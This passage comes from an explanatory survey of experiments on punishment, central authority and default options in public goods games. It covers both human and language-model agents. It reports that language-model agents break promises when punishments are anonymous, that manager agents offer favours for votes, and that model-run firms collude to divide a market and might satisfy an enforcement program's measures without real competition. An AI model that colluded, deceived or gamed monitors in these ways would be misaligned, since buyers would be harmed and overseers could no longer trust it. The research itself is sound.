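| Original study | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 | 6.0 |

In Warsaw and Oxford, the two cities that fell short, members were still spending heavily on sanctions in the thirtieth round, which took away much of what they had earned by cooperating. Low contributions did not explain the shortfall. Members in Valencia, where the original result held, contributed only moderately, far less than members in Warsaw, but they spent hardly anything on sanctions and did almost as well.

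A minority of punishers can keep a whole group's contributions high, as Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts. In the original study, about 22% of the members who gave a lot punished those who gave little. In the seven replications, the share ranged from 16% in Zurich to 30% in Bologna.

### Punishing the people who contribute

The punishers described so far mostly targeted free riders, but some people also punish those who gave as much as they did or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Fehr and Gächter's participants did a little of this and explained why in a questionnaire afterwards. Some had made a mistake. Some gave so much themselves that even an above-average contribution looked stingy to them. Others wanted to finish ahead of everyone else, which punishment can help with because, at least in small doses, it takes more from the target than it costs the punisher. Others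 wanted revenge for being punished in the previous round. They assumed that high contributors had punished them, although the display didn't show who had.

Antisocial punishment was rare in Zurich but is more common in some other places. In a study published in 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 16 participant pools around the world. In some pools people punished almost only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors about as much as low ones, and in several of these, allowing punishment did not raise cooperation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

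Punishment deters free riding to the extent that free riders are penalized more than contributors. If both penalties rise together, a selfish player is still better off keeping the tokens, and a conditional cooperator who gets fined for contributing has good reason to stop. This is an important limit on how far the replications above generalize, because all of them took place in Europe. Lo Iacono and colleagues advise against extending their conclusions to places with different cultural traditions.

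### Punishing the wrong person by mistake

A group can end up punishing its contributors without anyone wanting to, if players have poor information about who gave what. Suppose a free rider in the four-player game gains 12 tokens, as before, and the others misjudge each player with probability q. They take a full contributor for a free rider with that probability, and a free rider for a contributor. If they remove F tokens from everyone they believe to be a free rider, a free rider expects to lose (1 − q)F and a contributor qF. Contributing pays only if

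(1 − 2q) × F > 12.

The penalty F has to exceed 12 if no judgements are wrong, 15 if 10% are wrong, and 24 if 25% are wrong. If 50% are wrong, no penalty works, because players are equally likely to be punished whether or not they cooperate.

As errors become more common, the total cost of mistaken punishment grows faster than the penalty needed to deter free riding. Suppose that everyone contributes, that F is just large enough to deter, and that removing three tokens costs the punisher one. At an error rate of 10%, each player loses about 1.5 tokens a round to mistaken punishment and pays about 0.5 to punish others, a small part of the 12 tokens each gains from full cooperation. At 25%, each loses 6 and pays 2. At 30%, each loses 9 and pays 3, which cancels the whole gain. Above 30%, a group that punishes hard enough to deter free riding would be better off not cooperating at all.

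People seem to punish even when they have poor information about what others contributed. In a 2010 experiment, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni gave participants inaccurate reports of one another's contributions, and the participants kept punishing even when the reports were close to worthless. When the reports contained a fair amount of noise, punishment couldn't establish high contributions, and groups earned less than they would have without it. If a designer can't improve the information, it is sensible to require stronger evidence before anyone may punish, or to remove the option to punish.

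### Retaliation, and why winners don't punish

In most of these experiments, players never learn who punished them and can't strike back in the same round. Outside the laboratory, people usually can. In a 2008 study, Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups without punishment.

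Dreber and colleagues made retaliation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 104 participants in Boston. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another; otherwise, both players moved on to new partners. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in one treatment and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the other player. In half of the sessions, players had a third option of paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

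Adding punishment as a third option raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices when the benefit was 2, and from 43% to 60% when it was 3. Average payoffs did not change significantly, because punishment destroyed about as much as the extra cooperation added. Each cooperative choice adds the benefit minus the cost to the pair's total, which is 1 unit when the benefit is 2 and 2 units when it is 3. Defection only moves a unit from one player to the other, while each punishment destroys 5 units. When the benefit was 2, the extra cooperation added about 0.31 units per choice, and punishment, at 7.6% of choices, destroyed 0.38. When the benefit was 3, the extra cooperation added 0.33 and punishment destroyed 0.29.

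Punishment seldom restored cooperation. In one encounter, a player cooperated, the other defected, and the first player then punished four times in a row while the other kept defecting. They finished with −10 and −9 units. Other players answered punishment with punishment, and one punished first, even though their partner had just cooperated.

The players who earned most tended not to punish, and in the first treatment none of the top five ever did. When a partner defected, high earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish, so luck in partners doesn't explain the difference. Against a defector, a player gets 0 for the round by defecting and −2 by punishing.

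Dreber and colleagues concluded that costly punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other purposes, such as establishing dominance. That conclusion is too broad to cover groups. In a pair, a player can respond to a defector by withholding cooperation, which harms only the defector and doesn't require giving up any extra payoff. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, so punishment is useful there in a way it isn't between two people. The second-order free rider, who contributes but doesn't punish, still has an advantage over the punisher in groups.

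### Leaving punishment to an authority

Punishment by a central authority avoids several problems of peer punishment. Members cannot leave the punishing to others (second-order free riding), and one penalty replaces three uncoordinated ones. A punished player also has no peer to take revenge on. If the authority returns fines to the group, they deter as well as peer punishment does without destroying any of the group's earnings. However, an authority that misjudges people causes the same damage as a group that does, and members can no longer compensate if it is idle or unfair.

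In 2011 Baldassarri and Grossman reported an experiment with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. They gave one monitor per group the power to punish. Members elected the monitor in some groups, and a lottery picked the monitor in others. Farmers contributed more with a monitor than without one, and they contributed most when they had elected the monitor, although both kinds of monitor had the same powers.

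Because the right to elect a monitor was randomly assigned to groups, this is good evidence that people respond to how an authority got its position as well as to the penalties it can impose. It is weaker evidence on whether one monitor does better than a group of peers. Lo Iacono and colleagues list central sanctions, reputation systems and the exclusion of defectors among the institutions that future experiments should let people choose between.

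### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Groups that vote for a penalty often cooperate more than groups that have one imposed on them, but this could be because cooperative people vote for penalties. Suppose that 80% of people who voted for a fine and 40% of people who voted against it cooperate under it, whether their group adopted it or an experimenter imposed it. A group with three supporters and one opponent adopts the fine and cooperates 70% of the time. A group with two of each has the same fine imposed on it and cooperates 60% of the time. The group that adopted the fine cooperates ten percentage points more only because it has a larger share of supporters.

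Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman avoided this problem in a 2010 experiment. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine was large enough to make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. After the vote, a computer randomly selected whether the vote would count. If the vote didn't count, the computer randomly selected whether the fine would apply. Participants learned whether the group or the computer had made the decision, and then continued playing.

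The researchers therefore knew how every participant had voted, including those whose votes didn't count. Among people who had voted for the fine and were now playing under it, they could compare those whose group had chosen it with those who had it imposed by the computer. They could do the same among people who had voted against it. In the invented example, neither comparison would show a difference. In the experiment, the fine raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, and selection couldn't explain the gap.

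A vote might have this effect because people feel bound by a decision they took part in. They also learn about each other from the result. Someone who learns that a majority wanted the fine has reason to think that the others intend to cooperate, and a conditional cooperator will give more for that reason alone. People don't learn this about each other when a lottery picks the same fine.

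## What happens when language-model agents can be punished?

Peer punishment increases cooperation among people because some of them will give up some of their own resources to punish a free rider, and the free rider usually contributes more afterwards. A language-model agent might do only one of these things, or neither.

### Models that reward more than they punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a group with sanctions and a group without, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. The payoffs were the same, with 20 tokens to contribute in each round, but seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds instead of 12 people for 30. The agents couldn't send messages, and their labels changed every round. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

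The researchers tested four conventional models and three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. As in the original game, each agent earned 40 tokens a round if everyone free rode and 52 if everyone cooperated fully, before any sanctions. The last column shows what agents would have earned from contributions alone minus what they actually earned.

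| Agents | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (original study) | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
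| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Under these rules, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a token spent on punishment also takes three from the target, so four are destroyed. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and lost almost nothing. At high effort, o3-mini punished nearly as often as it rewarded and earned 37 tokens a round, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or used sanctions.

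Rewards could in principle deter free riding as well as punishment does. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six gives three tokens to every contributor and none to free riders, a free rider misses out on 18, and the group as a whole loses nothing. But this works only if the rewards depend on contributions, and an agent still saves tokens by letting others give the rewards.

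Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. The four conventional models kept contributions high or raised them. In groups of o1-mini, contributions fell to zero and agents left the group that had sanctions. o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort gave nearly the same amount every round, often about 10 tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between cooperating and defecting. However, the researchers could afford only one run of each of these two, compared with five for the other models.

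Llama and GPT-4o ended up close to where people did, but most people started in the group without sanctions and switched later. Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek chose the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time on average over the 15 rounds, so they must have chosen it almost from the start. They therefore had little chance to learn from experience that the other group did worse.

The agents also explained each decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the explanations. Arguments about the good of the group were 63 percentage points more common among agents whose contributions rose than among those whose contributions fell. The latter more often cited the Nash equilibrium or the advantage of free riding. These explanations are consistent with the agents' behaviour, but a model's written explanation may not match what produced its choice.

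This experiment shows that models seldom punish when they can also reward. It can't show how punishment affects cooperation, because all the models played under the same rules. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later experiments with central sanctions include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Fast, but use different games.

### Adding punishment to the standard game

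Measuring the effect of punishment requires testing the same model with and without it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) does this with six versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. The versions range from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The study is a working draft by an independent researcher, and its punishment results are in an appendix.

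The game is the usual four-player public goods game, played for ten rounds as in Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment. After each round, players can pay one token to take three from another player. The targeting slope in the table measures how much the punishment an agent receives changes with each extra token it contributes. A positive slope means high contributors receive more punishment than low contributors.

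| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Change | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
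| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – | – |

With punishment, the models contributed slightly less at every size, while people contributed about 12 tokens more. Much of the gain among people comes from stopping a decline in contributions that these models didn't show. Without punishment, people gave 0.9 tokens less each round, while Teo's models gave slightly more over time on average. The models still had room to improve, since they were 4 to 12 tokens short of full contribution in the last round.

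The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, which gives an agent a reason to contribute less. The largest model punished low contributors more. If Teo counts punishment in points, each of which removes three tokens, then each extra token an agent contributed saved it 0.75 tokens of punishment on average. An agent loses only 0.6 tokens by contributing one, so contributing more would have left it slightly better off, yet the largest model's contributions didn't rise.

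The prompts may explain this. Teo says that the appendix reproduces every prompt the agents received, but the prompts asking for a contribution list only past contributions and earnings, and none mentions punishment. Unlike a person, a model deciding how much to give can't remember the threat of punishment unless it is in the prompt. If the appendix is complete, these agents could detect punishment only by noticing that their earnings were lower than the contributions implied.

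Teo also looked for retaliation by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size, so there was no sign of retaliation. But the published punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, so it didn't show agents any earlier punishment they could retaliate against.

The antisocial punishment must therefore have another cause. Teo suggests that the models pick out the most conspicuous contributor, because two of the three that targeted high contributors did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation, since it began by targeting low contributors.

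Teo then kept the payoffs the same and changed only the name of the sanction, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. No name consistently led to higher contributions. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than the word for it, lowers contributions. But changing the name made a larger difference than adding the sanction did. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens when it was called a "fee", more than it did without any sanction.

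Teo reports no error margins for these figures, so the small declines in the table may be noise. A parser also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The safest conclusion is that these models showed nothing like the large gain seen in people.

### When the researchers write the punishment into the roles

Some experiments report that punishment helps language-model agents cooperate, but they differ from Teo's in important ways. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. Suppose four people eat together, and a premium meal costs 12 more than a budget meal but is worth only 8 more to the diner. Ordering it adds only 3 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner prefers the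 premium meal. If all four order it, each pays 12 more for a meal worth only 8 more.

Eight agents, in two groups, met in a simulated café or pub, and the prompt gave each of them one of four strategies:

- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and then cooperates for good.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
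- A moralist always cooperates, punishes defectors, and also punishes agents that fail to punish.

The strategies come from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson, in which moralists solve second-order free riding by also punishing those who fail to punish. After each meal, agents compared their results with another agent's and could adopt its strategy. The better the other agent had done, the more likely they were to switch.

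Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that explicit punishment encouraged cooperative norms, as Boyd and Richerson's model predicts. The agents' assigned roles make this result likely. Only reluctant cooperators ever defect, and they are instructed to stop as soon as somebody punishes them. If every agent follows its prompt and keeps its role, everyone cooperates once each reluctant cooperator has been punished once. The experiment shows that language models can act out these roles, but it does not show that they would choose to punish or would respond to punishment without such instructions.

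In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let the models decide whether to punish. The agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish, that grows back between rounds. It grows fastest at half its maximum size. If the maximum is 100 and the growth rate is 0.4, a stock of 50 grows by 10 a round, while a stock of 10 grows by only 3.6. A group that always leaves 50 behind can therefore take 10 every round.

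The agents receive no formula linking their actions to their payoffs, so they must infer the effects of overharvesting from the results. After each harvest they see what a few other agents did and earned, and they may pay to punish one of them. The group then proposes rules in ordinary language and votes for one, which all agents see in the next round.

Gupta and colleagues first checked the simulation with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. They report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation in various language models, but that some models sustain it much better than others. The agents can also copy successful peers and vote on a shared rule, so their cooperation is weak evidence for the effect of punishment alone. Punishment can also do harm because it reduces an agent's wealth. An agent whose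 wealth falls below zero drops out, and the researchers count the first dropout as the collapse of the group.

### Giving one agent the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* lets only one agent, the manager, punish others. Groups of five agents play a public goods game, each prompted to maximise its own earnings. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. The manager can then spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes three from the target or gives it three.

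Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager. However, in this comparison, only the agents with a manager could send each other messages. In other groups that could talk but had no manager, Grok cooperated 95% of the time and Qwen 62%. Talking could therefore account for most of the improvement.

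Groups of five different models give a fairer comparison because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, these groups cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, the only mix that left out Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the other five mixes fell to between 80.5% and 90%. A manager seems to matter when a group includes an agent that tends to defect, although each mix had only two runs without a manager.

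The manager may not have to punish or reward agents to get them to cooperate. In one experiment, a permanent manager from one model family supervised four agents from another. Qwen agents cooperated 91% to 95% of the time under managers from three other families, and the results list no punishments or rewards. The possibility of sanctions may have been enough, or the manager's messages and contributions may have influenced the agents.

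The results also vary a lot between experiments. Two separate experiments included groups with no manager and no communication. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated 64% and 97% of the time, respectively. Because supposedly identical conditions differ by 30 or 40 points, differences of 20 points between conditions are hard to interpret.

In another comparison, the researchers changed who could see the manager's punishments. Either everyone saw them, only the target saw them, or they were anonymous, meaning the target lost tokens without learning who was responsible or why. The researchers counted how often agents promised a contribution and gave substantially less. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their promises when everyone could see punishments, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of them, respectively, when punishments were anonymous.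 DeepSeek kept its promises under all three rules, and Qwen broke about 21% of its promises whether punishments were public or anonymous. The increases are small and the study gives no error margins, so it is unclear whether public punishment makes agents more honest.

Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups of identical models re-elected the first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced the manager in only 4 of 48. The sitting manager could vote for itself, while the other agents often split their votes. Groups of identical models also earned about as much with an elected manager as with a permanent one, whereas the Ugandan farmers contributed more when they had elected their monitor.

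Paying the manager five tokens a round encouraged private deals. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered favours in exchange for votes or support. With a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, and only GPT-4o made no offers. Of the deals the researchers could trace to the end, 18% went through. Giving authority to a language-model agent can therefore create problems that a fixed rule doesn't have.

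### Why the experiments disagree

Agents need a reason to avoid a penalty. The prompts in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tell them to maximise their earnings, so losing tokens works against their goal. The neutral prompt that Teo used to test punishment contains no such instruction. People usually want the money they can win in an experiment, but a language model may treat tokens as unimportant unless it is told that they matter.

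Agents also need to know that the penalty exists. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include past sanctions in the prompt, but Teo's published contribution prompts leave them out. Teo's agents may never have received a threat, so the result is poor evidence that language models ignore threats.

The experiments also differ in who decides to punish. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues assign certain agents to do it, so somebody reliably punishes defectors. Teo and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues leave the decision to the models, which often punish contributors or prefer to give rewards. An experiment with assigned punishers can therefore succeed where one without them fails, even if the agents respond to punishment in the same way.

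Newer and larger models may also behave differently. Teo's models kept contributing in the last round even when the prompt announced it was the last. Teo contrasts this with a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which more capable models stopped cooperating at the end of a game. Agents that plan ahead may respond more to a credible threat of punishment, but they would also have less reason to pay to punish others near the end.

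### A written prohibition compared with an enforced one

Some of these problems disappear if a program detects violations and imposes fixed penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Each firm's prompt tells it to maximise its long-run profit. The firms can't talk, but they see past quantities and prices. Here the firms' cooperation harms buyers, so the sanctions are meant to prevent it.

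The experiment builds on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), whose figures show why the firms might cooperate. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product on sale. One firm can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. If both compete, the cheaper producer of each product sells about 47 units and the other firm about 27, at a price of roughly 63. Each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead sells only the product it makes cheaply, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800.

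This arrangement is a social dilemma for the firms. Either one could earn another 200 by also selling 20 units of the other's product, but this would cost the other firm 600. The arrangement can last only if neither firm does this.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, the firms faced no restrictions. In the second, every prompt included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions. The notice specified no penalty. In the third, a program enforced penalties as follows:

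1. It checks past quantities for four warning signs: both firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, their quantities staying nearly equal, one firm dominating a product, or a firm concentrating on one product.
2. If the evidence is strong enough, the firm first receives a warning, which costs nothing. If the problem continues, it has to pay fines.
3. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. If coordination persists, the program can suspend the firm, which then sells nothing for several rounds.
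4. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces the fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire after a set time.
5. Each firm's next prompt describes its status and any penalties, tells it how to recover, and reports the other firm's status.

The program can use only the penalties listed in a public file, and it records every action in a log. No language model takes part in detecting violations or setting fines.

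The fines deter collusion if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm about 356 extra per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a firm that considers only this fine should stop if the chance of receiving it is above 56%. A 75% fine is 1,350, so a chance of about 26% is enough.

To measure collusion, the researchers compared the market with what would happen if each firm independently maximised its profit. They combined how far one firm dominated each product and how much each firm specialised into a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They measured dominance by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example, this sum is about 0.54 when the firms compete and 1 when they divide the market completely, an increase of 86%. Any increase above 80% counts as severe.

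The study covered three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two firms used the same model in three of the six line-ups and different models in the other three. The researchers ran each line-up 15 times under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set.

| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
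| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, but its effect depended on the model. It lowered the mean score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties lowered the score in all six line-ups (p = 0.031, the lowest p-value possible in the researchers' statistical test with only six line-ups).

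The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because the messages to the firms changed as well. Under enforcement, firms repeatedly received instructions to sell both products and avoid dividing the market, along with reports on their progress. The written prohibition never changed, and firms under it had to work out for themselves how to reconcile the ban on a profitable strategy with an instruction to maximise their profit. A fourth set of rules, with the same messages as enforcement but no fines, would show how much the fines contributed.

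The program also monitors nearly the same things the researchers use to measure collusion. A firm can improve its score by selling some of each product, even if both firms keep total output low and prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy the measure without competing properly. Total profits fell by 16% under enforcement, but part of this drop is the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

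The threat of penalties wasn't enough to stop the firms from dividing the market. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Many firms kept dividing the market until they were fined, and some continued after that. By round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than $3,000 in penalties and was facing a fine of 100% of its profits, but it had not yet shown the improvement it needed for relief.

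## Do default options change how much people contribute?

A default option selects one choice in advance but leaves payoffs unchanged, unlike punishment, which makes free riding less profitable. An inaction default, which applies when someone makes no choice, can raise contributions just by covering people who forget to play, while a pre-filled value can raise them only by changing what people decide.

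### Why might people stick with a default?

Changing a default takes effort. If that effort is why defaults change contributions, people should either keep the default exactly or replace it with the amount they would have contributed without it. The default should have a large effect when changing it is a nuisance and almost none when it takes a second to type another number.

People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it. If so, contributions should change about as much when the experimenter presents the same amount as advice, and the effect should depend on who chose the amount.

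Anchoring would produce a different pattern, in which even people who reject the default contribute an amount close to it because they start from the number on the screen and adjust too little. That number may also influence them in a later task.

A default could also signal what others will do. Conditional cooperators who expect a high default to raise other people's contributions will give more themselves. This effect should fade in a repeated game once players see what others give.

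Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner (2014), in *Are default contributions sticky*, tried to separate some of the explanations for default effects in a public goods game. They presented a suggested contribution either as the default or as plain advice, and either a person or a computer chose the amount. People were significantly more likely to contribute the suggested amount when it was the default. Advice and expectations about others did not seem to be the main reason, so effort and anchoring remain candidates.

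Liu and Riyanto (2017) report in *The limit to behavioral inertia and the power of default* that a default influenced only people with low cognitive skills in a 2009 experiment by Altmann and Falk. This suggests that defaults work on people who think less about the decision, rather than on those who work out what the default implies about others.

### Deleting the number but staying near it

Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015), in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, tested pre-filled values with 227 economics students in Copenhagen. Each student filled in the table that Fischbacher and colleagues had used to identify conditional cooperators. It had 21 cells, one for each possible average contribution by the others. Some students got blank cells, some got a zero in every cell, which is a free rider's strategy, and some got values equal to the others' average. Students could overwrite any number.

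Most students changed the default numbers. Only 8.6% kept the zeros and 18.4% kept the matching numbers. Even these figures overstate the defaults' effect, because some students would have chosen the same numbers anyway. Among students given blank cells, 6.5% entered all zeros and 13% entered the matching numbers.

Students who saw zeros as the default gave an average answer of 7.9 tokens across the table, while those who saw matching numbers gave 9.5. The zeros produced about six percentage points more free riders, which can explain only about 0.5 tokens of the gap. The rest must come mainly from students who replaced the default with a number closer to it than they would otherwise have chosen, as anchoring predicts.

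The students then played ten rounds of an ordinary public goods game in reshuffled groups, with no default. Those who had seen the matching numbers gave about 1.9 tokens more per round than those who had seen zeros. The gap was 1.7 tokens in the first five rounds and 2.1 in the last five. Students who had seen blank cells gave an amount in between, which did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore shows a difference between two opposite defaults, but not that a cooperative default leads to higher contributions than no default.

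The gap didn't shrink, which is surprising because in the earlier model of a fading push, where players give 0.8 times what others gave, two thirds of a gap disappears within five rounds. The default may have changed how students thought about the game, as Fosgaard and Piovesan suggest. But there were only three sessions for each version of the table, and students who meet in reshuffled groups influence one another. The main test treated students as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

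### A default on a shared resource

A later experiment tested how a pre-filled value affects people's choices, both while it is on the screen and after it disappears. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to play a common-pool resource game in fixed groups of four, with almost the same payoffs as the language-model version described earlier. For the first five of ten rounds, some groups saw a default of 11 tokens and others saw a default of 23, while a control group saw none. Everyone had two minutes to choose, and the researchers removed people who ran out of time, so nobody could leave the decision to the default.

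If all four players took 11 tokens, each earned 13.2 points, close to the most the group could achieve. If all four took 23, each earned nothing. But a player who took 23 while the others took 11 earned 20.7, so the higher default tempted anyone who expected the others to take less.

The high default increased average extraction compared with the control group and the low default reduced it, but both effects were temporary. The effect of the low default faded faster. In a preprint of the same study, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2024) reported that the low default reduced extraction only in the first two rounds. Players could still see the default when its effect ended, so its removal cannot explain why the effect faded. Players saw how much the group had taken after every round, and this information may have replaced any expectations the default had created.

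The effect also depended on how cooperative the person was. Before the game, participants had divided money between themselves and others in a test that classed them as more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperative people took more when the default was 23, and selfish people took less when it was 11. So each default mainly affected people who would otherwise have chosen a very different amount.

Other evidence on what happens after a default is removed is mixed. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite two studies. In an experiment by Cappelletti, Mittone and Ploner, fewer people contributed the default amount once the default was removed. In a 2019 study by Ghesla and colleagues, pro-social defaults had no effect on later, unrelated decisions.

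### More people at the default, same average

Bruns and Perino (2018), in *Point at, Nudge, or Push Private Provisions to a Public Good*, ran an online experiment in which people could pay for climate protection. Setting a default or recommending an amount made people more likely to choose that amount, but there was no evidence that either changed the average contribution. The interventions were less effective when the amount was attributed to an expert or a politician, which fits poorly with the idea that people follow defaults because they trust the advice.

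A default in the middle of the range can easily change what individuals give without changing the total. Suppose one person would have given 5 euros and another 15, but with a default of 10, both give 10. Together they still give 20 euros.

Altmann and co-authors studied defaults among real donors on an online charity platform. The default was always the most common positive gift, but total donations stayed the same because it led some people to give more and others to give less. The platform also asked donors to contribute to its own running costs, and a higher default for that contribution raised the total it received. These opposing effects can't cancel out when the default is to give nothing or everything, because nobody can give less than nothing or more than everything.

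### Opting in and opting out

Liu and Riyanto's own experiment combined the two designs. They had 284 students in Singapore play eight paid rounds in reshuffled groups of four, with 100 points each per round. Under the opt-out rule, players had to choose a contribution above zero unless they opted out. Under the opt-in rule, players contributed nothing unless they opted in and chose an amount. The rules therefore set a default for taking part, but not for how much to give.

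The students played either a standard game or a threshold game. In the threshold game, the pot paid out only if the group put in at least 200 points, and otherwise players got half their contributions back.

| Game and rule | Gave something | Average gift of those who gave | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no default | 66.5% | 41.8 | 27.8 |
| Standard, opt-out | 85.7% | 40.7 | 34.9 |
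| Standard, opt-in | 73.2% | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Threshold, no default | 88.8% | 63.6 | 56.5 |
| Threshold, opt-out | 83.3% | 62.0 | 51.7 |
| Threshold, opt-in | 91.4% | 65.0 | 59.4 |

In the standard game, the opt-out rule raised contributions by about a quarter, entirely because more people gave something. Under the opt-in rule, people went against the default in almost three quarters of their choices, but their gifts were small. Liu and Riyanto think people opted in because they didn't want to look like free riders, and a small gift is enough to avoid that.

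The opt-out rule didn't raise contributions in the threshold game. After adjusting for other differences, contributions were about 5.6 points lower with it than with no default. A threshold of 200 already gives four players an obvious target of 50 each, so a default adds little. But with only three independent clusters of students per condition, the small drop may not be real. Defaults can still matter in games with a threshold. In a 2016 experiment by Bynum and colleagues, groups missed the threshold more often when the default contribution was zero.

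### Ten days, with real absences

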